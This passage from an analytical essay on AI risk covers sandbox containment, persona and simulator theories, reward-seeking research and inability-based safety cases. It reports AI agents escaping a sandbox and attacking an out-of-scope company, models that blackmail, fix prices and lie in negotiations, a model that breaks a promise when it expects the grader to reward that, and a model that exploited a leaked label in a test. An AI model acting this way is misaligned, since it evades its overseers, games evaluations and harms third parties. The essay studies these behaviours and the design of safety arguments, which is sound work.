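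The second half of LeCun's explanation is stronger. All the agents had access to one shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI has since said that it is building more isolated sandboxes. But this explanation doesn't depend on what language models understand, so someone who believed that the agents had an excellent model of the world could accept all of it. If anything, it implies that the agents were skilled, since a leak in a sandbox matters only if something inside can find it.

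LeCun's confidence therefore depends on the engineering prediction that the people who build sandboxes can stay ahead of the agents inside them. Cotra doubts this. She told the news site Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if nothing else changes, because in six months agents will be much more capable and, with the same motives, will look hard for holes. OpenAI's timeline gives her some support. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the shared service and tightened access to it, but agents had a new message board running on the date the timeline gives for the rebuild.

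LeCun could answer that the engineers who rebuilt the service did not know what they were dealing with, so nobody had yet made a serious attempt at containment. This is fair, because although one OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, the leaders handling the July outage had not grasped what it meant. But the reply is hard to reconcile with his argument that AI will not take people by surprise because it improves gradually. Gradual change warns only people who recognise it, and OpenAI had about six weeks in which to do so.

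### Regulating deployment and not research

LeCun advised the British parliamentarians to leave research and development alone and to regulate companies' and governments' deployments of AI that may greatly affect people's rights. He thinks rules on research help the largest companies, which can afford to comply, and shut out their competitors. The biggest risk he sees in AI is that a few companies will control the assistants through which most people get their information. Neither concern depends on whether language models have world models, and people who expect very capable AI can share both.

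Leaving research unregulated, as LeCun wants, is safe only if a model can do little harm before someone releases it. That would be true of a model that could not plan. But the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the victim was a different company. A law that began at deployment would not have covered that model unless it counted running an agent on a networked computer as deployment. This broader definition would keep much of what LeCun wants. A university could still train and publish models freely, and its duties would begin when it gave a model tools and a network connection.

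His own comparison supports the same conclusion. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation authorities require permission even for a prototype's test flights, long before an airline can buy the aircraft.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has long argued that language models lack robust models of the world. For example, a model may recite the rules of chess correctly and then make an illegal move. LeCun takes such weaknesses as a reason not to worry about extinction, but they make Marcus worry about companies releasing unreliable systems to enormous numbers of people. In testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he called for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and for an agency with the power to recall products. He also signed the 2023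 pause letter, which asked for a restriction on research.

The two men could agree about what goes on inside a language model and still disagree about policy. They differ over how much harm unreliable systems do when millions of people use them, and over whether regulators would restrain the big companies or protect them from competition. Anyone who bases a policy on the claim that language models lack world models also has to defend answers to those questions.

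### If AMI Labs succeeds

LeCun finds it reassuring that current AI systems lack world models, but he is trying to build systems that have them, and an early version already works in a narrow setting. He and his colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on video, then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot footage. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, this version planned how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any training data from those robots.

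The name stands for "joint embedding predictive architecture". The network does not try to predict every pixel of the next image. It turns what the camera sees into a compact summary, s, and predicts the summary that would follow an action, a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The system plans by using the transition model, f, to predict the outcomes of different sequences of actions, then picking a sequence whose predicted outcome is close to a picture of the goal. Being able to move a cup does not make a system dangerous. But if LeCun's company achieves the same kind of planning in the world at large, the claim that AI systems cannot plan will be false and will no longer support the argument that they are safe.

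His answer is that such systems can be safe by design. In Seoul he said that future goal-driven systems would check safety constraints before acting, and would not have to rely only on rules learned in training. He admitted that this is hard, but considers it a problem engineers can solve. In the notation above, the system would choose the actions that minimise C(sₙ), the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, subject to

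g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

where g is a function that rises above zero whenever a state breaks a rule.

This would be a real improvement on current practice. LeCun concedes that users can get a language model to break its rules with the right prompt, and that further training cannot fully prevent this. A check that runs on every plan would be harder to bypass that way. But it would only be as good as f, because the system would approve a harmful plan if it failed to predict the harm. If f misses a violation at one step in a thousand, independently each time, the chance that it misses nothing over a plan of 1,000 risky steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

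A more accurate f would reduce those misses, but it would not help with a badly written g. It is easy enough to write a rule that a robot arm must not touch a person, but much harder to write one against deceiving people in terms of whatever summaries the network has learned. The planner also searches for the best plan that g allows, so as its predictions improve, it gets better at finding plans that satisfy the rule as written but defeat the rule's purpose. Cotra's worry about sandboxes applies here too.

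The July agents had the relevant knowledge, because they had recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope, and they attacked it anyway. A binding constraint of the kind LeCun describes might have stopped them, but only if someone had thought to write it and OpenAI had left it on during a test with reduced safeguards.

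## The view that imitators of human text have no aims of their own

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made plans, and a plan must have a goal. Some people accept that language models can write competent plans but deny that the models want what the plans would achieve. On this view, a network that learned to imitate human writing produces the words of people and characters who want things, without wanting anything itself.

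People who hold this view often also claim that a system that learned from human writing can't go far beyond what humans can do. They often add that when AI models appear to scheme, either the models are continuing a story from their training text or researchers are misreading them.

### A simulator with nobody behind the mask

In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI debated whether it would be safest to build agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out commands or oracles that answer questions. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that language models like GPT are none of these.

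Janus compares a model that imitates human text to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person walking and a rock falling, and the person's goals are not goals of the laws. A base model can likewise continue a saint's sermon, a murderer's confession or a weather report, and any goals in the text belong to the character. A comment on the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes janus's remark that GPT role-plays but is not a role-player, since "role-player" implies that there is someone behind the role.

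This view draws its strength from how developers train base models. Pre-training rewards only accurate prediction, not the later effects of the text. A network that nudged stories towards endings it preferred would predict worse, and training would correct it. The theorem that links success at many goals to a transition model also does not cover agents that optimise only their next step.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, refines this picture by comparing a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who studies one part in advance. The chatbot begins a conversation without a settled character. It maintains a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the conversation so far, and refines that distribution as the conversation continues. Shanahan and his co-authors favour the language of role play because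 it lets people speak of a chatbot's "beliefs" and "goals" without forgetting how unlike a human it is.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, is the current version of this view. It proposes that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers are wary of attributing goals to the network, but think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

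Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm humans. This makes sense if training shifts the model toward the sort of character who would write such code, because a person who slips security holes into someone else's program is probably malicious. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was the same. Another team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the effect. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

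Other results fit this view less well. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a maths problem about dice and a plan for poisoning a city's water. When the text broke off just before the result, Claude continued it with "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave heads and tails about 50 per cent each, as a simulator of fair coins should. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes.

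They are also unsure whether personas account for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. For instance, if developers rewarded a network for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its personas had that goal.

### What a character can do with tools

A system can be unsafe even if its network has no aims of its own. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it agreed with rival sellers to fix prices and lied to suppliers and others in negotiations. In a real business, customers would have overpaid whether the price-fixer was the network or only a character it was playing. The distinction still matters to developers, who need to know what to change.

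*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, describes a further danger. A good predictor must be able to predict dangerous authors as well as harmless ones, and AI systems now write some of the world's text. If someone gives a very powerful predictor the opening of a paper too brilliant for any human to have written, the most likely author may be a superhuman AI. Even with no aims of its own, the predictor would then write whatever that AI would write, including any deception.

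The reassurance therefore needs a further premise about which characters the model will play. Marks and colleagues suggest making that premise true by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, because otherwise the Assistant may resemble fictional AIs like the Terminator. They cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

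### Whether human writing sets a ceiling

The claim that imitation stops at human level has a sensible basis. Training a model to predict the moves of average chess players doesn't reward it for finding better moves than they would. If the model assigns high probability to a brilliant move and the player blunders instead, its score falls.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, points out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers that are each the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment reports what happened, while someone predicting the next line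 has to work out the result before reading it.

So the training target isn't limited to human level. That doesn't show how close a real network gets to it, and no language model has learned to factor enormous numbers by reading lists of them. Even if a network acquired superhuman skill, human writing could still limit what a pure predictor produces, because the most probable continuation of an ordinary person's homework is ordinary homework.

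Reinforcement learning removes this limit wherever a program can check the answer. In 2017, networks that began with random weights and saw no human games reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. It is less clear whether the same kind of training teaches language models much that is new. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

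Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early example of training a language model in this way. It combined the model with the learning method behind the chess and Go results, and practised by attempting proofs that a program could check. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the students had. The best humans could match that result, but AlphaProof learned partly from checked attempts and not only from imitating human proofs.

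Even if such proofs only recombine human ideas, as a defender of the ceiling might say, that offers little reassurance, since a new cyberattack can also be built from known techniques. A more plausible objection is that mathematics is unusual because a proof can be checked exactly. These results are much weaker evidence about politics or business strategy, where good feedback is slow and ambiguous. Hacking is closer to mathematics, though, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

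### Whether scheming is a story

Researchers use "scheming" to mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with 1970s research on whether apes could master language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the ape projects, raised a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that Nim was making sentences. After studying the videotapes, he concluded in 1979 that Nim had largely been following his teachers' prompts.

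Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

An example from Anthropic shows how easily a transcript could mislead. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, including a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips and a plan to keep it secret. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this. Paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the model had apparently picked a plausible secret for an AI character.

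Still, explaining where a behaviour came from doesn't make it harmless. Blackmail harms the victim even if the model learned it from villains in novels. Fiction also doesn't explain every case by itself. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that would resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced this largely to the "teacher", another model whose answers had served as its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not. They still do not know which features of the examples pass on the behaviour.

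This supports Summerfield and colleagues' warning against inferring a motive from a striking act. Their criticism is better read as a demand for experiments with proper comparisons. It does not show that models have no hidden aims, and a developer who cited it as evidence of safety would be mistaking weak evidence of scheming for evidence against it. Researchers have since run some such experiments on a related question, whether reinforcement learning gives a model a goal.

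### What rewards add to imitation

Reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, favours whatever text earns a high score from a grader, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. A model can earn high scores by doing each task as intended, but it can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that.

Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. It is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each. In one experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. This was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because the AI had no concept of a reward. A model that considers cheating on a test, and refrains only because the grader might notice, is reward-seeking even though it behaves properly.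 It might behave differently if it thought nobody was checking.

An honest model and a reward-seeker behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They started with a harmless choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and blog posts, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

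If R₁ is the share of programs with single quotes from the first copy and R₂ the share from the second, then

gap = R₁ − R₂

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the users. The researchers mostly report it in log-odds, which work better for shares near 0 or 100 per cent. The documents described what graders and users liked but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no example to copy. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might have recognised from them that it was being tested.

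The researchers first tested the method on three models, each trained to please one of three authorities: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases, but did worse with the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. This run was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

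The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each broke the promise:

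| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much less honest than the early one when it believed that lying would be rewarded, but more honest when it believed the reward was for honesty. A developer who tested it only when it expected honesty to be rewarded would have concluded that training had improved its character. In one selected transcript, the late model recalled that leadership treated any lie as a serious failure, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether tests passed, and decided to make the promise and break it.

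A supporter of the persona view could explain these results by suggesting that reinforcement learning selected a character who wants to please graders, and that the documents told that character what graders like. Marks and colleagues report a similar effect, in which a model that had read that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German answered in German when told to be Pangolin. But this explanation gives up the reassuring claim that the system has no aims of its own. If the character steers towards a high score across many tasks, and the character is what acts, then the system has an aim in the only sense that affects what it does.

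The evidence is limited to one training run and mostly to short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the documents need more work, but acknowledge that other training runs could differ from o3's.

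Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests gave further support. In a choice between two ways of writing a list, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The Hugging Face attack fits the same pattern because the agents were trying to find out how a scorer worked, but it can't show how they came to care about the scorer.

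### How training selects an aim nobody chose

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward an interest in graders. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track how training can spread a trait that the reward never targets. In its simplest form, which ignores changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next, the equation is

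Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the share of a model's attempts that show the trait, w is the reward each attempt receives, and w̄ is the average reward. If attempts with the trait tend to receive more reward, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of a model's attempts include reasoning about its grader. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the share that include such reasoning rises to about 11.8 per cent after one round and, with the same advantage, to about 81 per cent after 20. Real training adjusts weights and doesn't copy attempts, so the speed is only illustrative, but a small, steady advantage can make a rare habit the most common one.

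The size of that advantage may depend on how varied the training is. A trick such as editing a particular test file works in one kind of task, while figuring out what a grader wants can help in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general theory. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could supply some of the theory that Summerfield and colleagues found missing.

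If *Physics of RL* is right about diverse training, the claim that language models have no aims is strongest for a base model and weakens as developers train on the wider range of tasks that a useful general agent needs. Højmark and colleagues suggest watching the gap during training, since a sudden rise might warn developers that the grader is rewarding something they did not intend. The gap would be a good indicator for as long as the method works, but they are unsure how long that will be, because a more capable model might notice that its beliefs were planted and hide its preferences.

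## Safety cases that rest on what models fail to do in tests

When an AI company releases a model, it argues that its staff tried to get the model to do something dangerous and that the model failed. It rarely argues that the model understands nothing. Both are reassuring arguments based on a shortcoming, but people have measured the failure to do dangerous things and can measure it again on the next model. Since 2024 OpenAI has had to give up arguing that its models fail such tests for some of the most serious risks in biology and cybersecurity. For automated research, outside reviewers have found one developer's evidence of such failure thin.

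The argument is usually part of a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of following fixed design rules. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must state the objective (how much risk is acceptable), the argument, the evidence and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

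### How an inability argument works

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four ways to argue that a powerful AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would not cause one even if it could (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as systems improve, because each can apply to systems too capable for the previous one.

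Inability is a demanding standard. The system must be unable to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on a server that nobody monitors and with plenty of computing power. To show this, a developer has to defend six claims:

1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, has listed what users or the system itself could do if nothing restrained them.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them can't carry out the listed plans either.
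3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer trains it to do them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will keep failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding routes to harm as the users and the system are.

The argument relies heavily on the claim about training. A test shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and time it had. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on capability, because other prompts, longer runs or better tools might bring out more. A lower bound is enough to prove that a model can do something, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. Clymer and colleagues get closer to one by training the model on examples of people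 doing the task. If it still fails, they consider that strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods the examples cover. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence.

A run of failures can also be due to chance. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who made 300 attempts would probably succeed at least once. A developer therefore has to consider how many attempts an attacker could make, as well as how often the model fails.

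Clymer and colleagues expect the comparison between the red team and the rest of the world to be hard to defend. A few specialists test a model for some weeks, and then a very large number of people get it and start connecting it to other software. The developer could argue that the added software will help only a little, and could also promise to watch for improvements and reassess.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the method to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They define a risk model as a combination of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In their example, an AI system lets a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer designs exercises for each risk model, runs them under set conditions, and checks whether the system raises the attacker to a higher skill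 tier. The developer also lists "defeaters" for every inference, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That reasoning fits people, who mostly learn easy things first, but may not fit models. Goemans and colleagues also separate familiar attacks, which a developer can list and test, from new kinds that nobody has thought of. The developer can't test for the new kinds, so it has to watch for them after release and promise to revise the safety case if one appears.

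Researchers disagree about whether a safety case should set a numerical limit on risk. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues refuse to set a number because they think nobody can yet connect test scores to probabilities that small. This seems right, and Ord and colleagues' point about calculated risks applies here, since the chance of a mistake somewhere in the six claims is surely far greater than one in ten million.

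### Why this premise can fail in public

None of the six claims mentions understanding. An inability argument depends on the model having failed the tasks, so a developer would have no reason to withdraw the argument even if the developer's staff became convinced that the model understood language perfectly. The argument would no longer hold if the next model completed the tasks, even if that model was only predicting text.

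No test result can refute the claim that language models cannot, in principle, understand. But if a developer's safety case rests on its model scoring below the 31 per cent that experts score on a test, the developer has to give up that argument when the model scores 56 per cent.

A red team's beliefs about whether models understand can still influence an inability argument by affecting the team's judgements. Someone who thinks models only recombine what they have read may leave new kinds of attack off the list or see little need to repeat the tests. Writing out the defeaters helps a reviewer see what the team assumed without testing.

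The developer also has to judge how long the failure will last. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a buffer for a year of better prompts and supporting software and for a limited amount of further training. Once the system has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. A completely new model needs a new case anyway, so a second calculation concerns how soon a developer's future models will outgrow the argument. If the dangerous level of some ability is m times the present level, and the ability doubles every d months, the time left is

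T = d × log₂(m)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete tasks four times as long as they can now. They would reach that level in 16 months at the first rate and in about nine at the second. Newer models have since gone beyond the projections, so it could take less than nine months.

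### Biology

In early 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation and at OpenAI separately compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet on tasks related to planning a biological attack. Both studies found that the models added little, which supported an inability argument for the models of that time.

The argument lasted a little over a year at OpenAI. The company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole process without people. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching High in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards and wider testing. In December 2025, after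 testing more than 30 models, AISI reported that in parts of chemistry and biology the leading ones far surpassed experts with doctorates (full results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, summary in MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025)).

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against the High threshold with four sets of questions about laboratory work. It based the pass marks on how well human experts did:

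| Questions about | Number of questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra refused many of the questions about unwritten know-how, so its result on that test depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI counts them as successes. That is the right choice for an inability argument, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to answer, and someone may find a way to get past it. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four tests.

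OpenAI describes its High rating as a precaution. It adds that studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change the conclusion, since answering questions about an experiment is different from helping a novice carry one out. The company no longer has evidence that Astra can't help a novice build a weapon, and under an inability argument that is enough to require safeguards, even though the company hasn't shown that Astra can. It also thinks two of the four tests may be too easy to tell strong models apart, and may retire them.

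The inability argument still holds for the Critical threshold. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the pass mark on all of them. On one it scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600, nearly identical to the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another it scored 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60. These gaps are reassuring only if the pass marks are set correctly, and OpenAI calls the marks preliminary. It based those for the three newest tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

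A very low score can also be misleading evidence of inability. On an older test of the same kind, Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI is retiring that test. When its staff read the transcripts, they found that some earlier versions of the model had used a label left in the files to work out how many of the options were correct. With this flaw, the test can't show whether a model is able or unable to do the biology.

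Outside testers found uneven progress. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, recorded its highest score so far on a virology test, 57.8 per cent. Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens, and worse on another test. Someone who saw only one of these results could have concluded that models were improving quickly or that they had stopped improving.

### Cybersecurity

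The argument failed faster for hacking, in stages the public could follow. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models solved 27 per cent of a set of capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and 76 per cent that November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical rating. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

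An inability argument, applied honestly, ends when the developer "cannot rule out" that the model has the capability. The developer has the burden of proof, so it has to act when it can no longer show that the model is incapable, which may be well before anyone shows that the model is capable. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

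Astra scored 100 per cent on a public set of 41 exercises, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also watched Astra break into a web browser and an operating system. They could stop it for safety reasons but were not allowed to give it ideas.

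An outside company's results are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on exercises with real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although OpenAI describes the browser and operating system in its own trials as hardened. Someone who reads the threshold strictly could therefore dispute the Critical rating. A safety case does not depend on settling that dispute, because a developer would have to show that Astra cannot carry out such attacks, and nobody could conclude that from the two sets of results.

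The table also bears on the assumption that a system that fails at easy tasks will fail at hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy exercises than on the hard ones, and Astra did better on the hard exercises than on the medium ones. Irregular assigned the difficulty grades, which evidently don't match what is difficult for the models. A tester who stopped after the easiest risk models might have missed what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

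In another of Irregular's tests, Astra's average success rate on ten long attack scenarios was 59 per cent, but over repeated attempts it solved nine of the ten at least once. Attackers can usually try again, so for most purposes nine out of ten is the more relevant figure.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder trial. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which represented a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12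 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards and in any realistic setting, and plenty of real companies have nobody watching their network at night, so only the head start gives someone defending such an argument much reason to discount the result.

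AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on it and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a developer who had only this test would have had no warning that a threshold was near. Irregular's graded exercises would have been more useful, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already succeeding on them some of the time.

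For hacking, then, OpenAI now relies on the arguments that Clymer and colleagues call control and trustworthiness. It restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users, monitors what the model does and trains it to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to overcome its refusals, Astra turned down 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

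### Automated research

AI companies also test whether their models could take over the work of researchers, because a company that automated its own research might develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone could check them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still argue that their models can't do this work. That claim is harder to test, because research has no clear sign of success like the captured flag in a hacking exercise.

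Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May 2026, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the answers were weak evidence about the level of risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

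METR also objected to the list of routes to harm. Anthropic had asked whether its models could automate research completely. METR replied that a model might greatly speed up AI research long before then, and that this could also contribute to the danger. In terms of the six claims, the red team had left out a route, so no result on the others could have completed the argument. The omission looked more serious in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

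METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR's agreement was reasonable, but a lack of such reports is evidence only after a model has been in use for some months. A developer who depends on that evidence has to release the model before finding out whether releasing it was safe.

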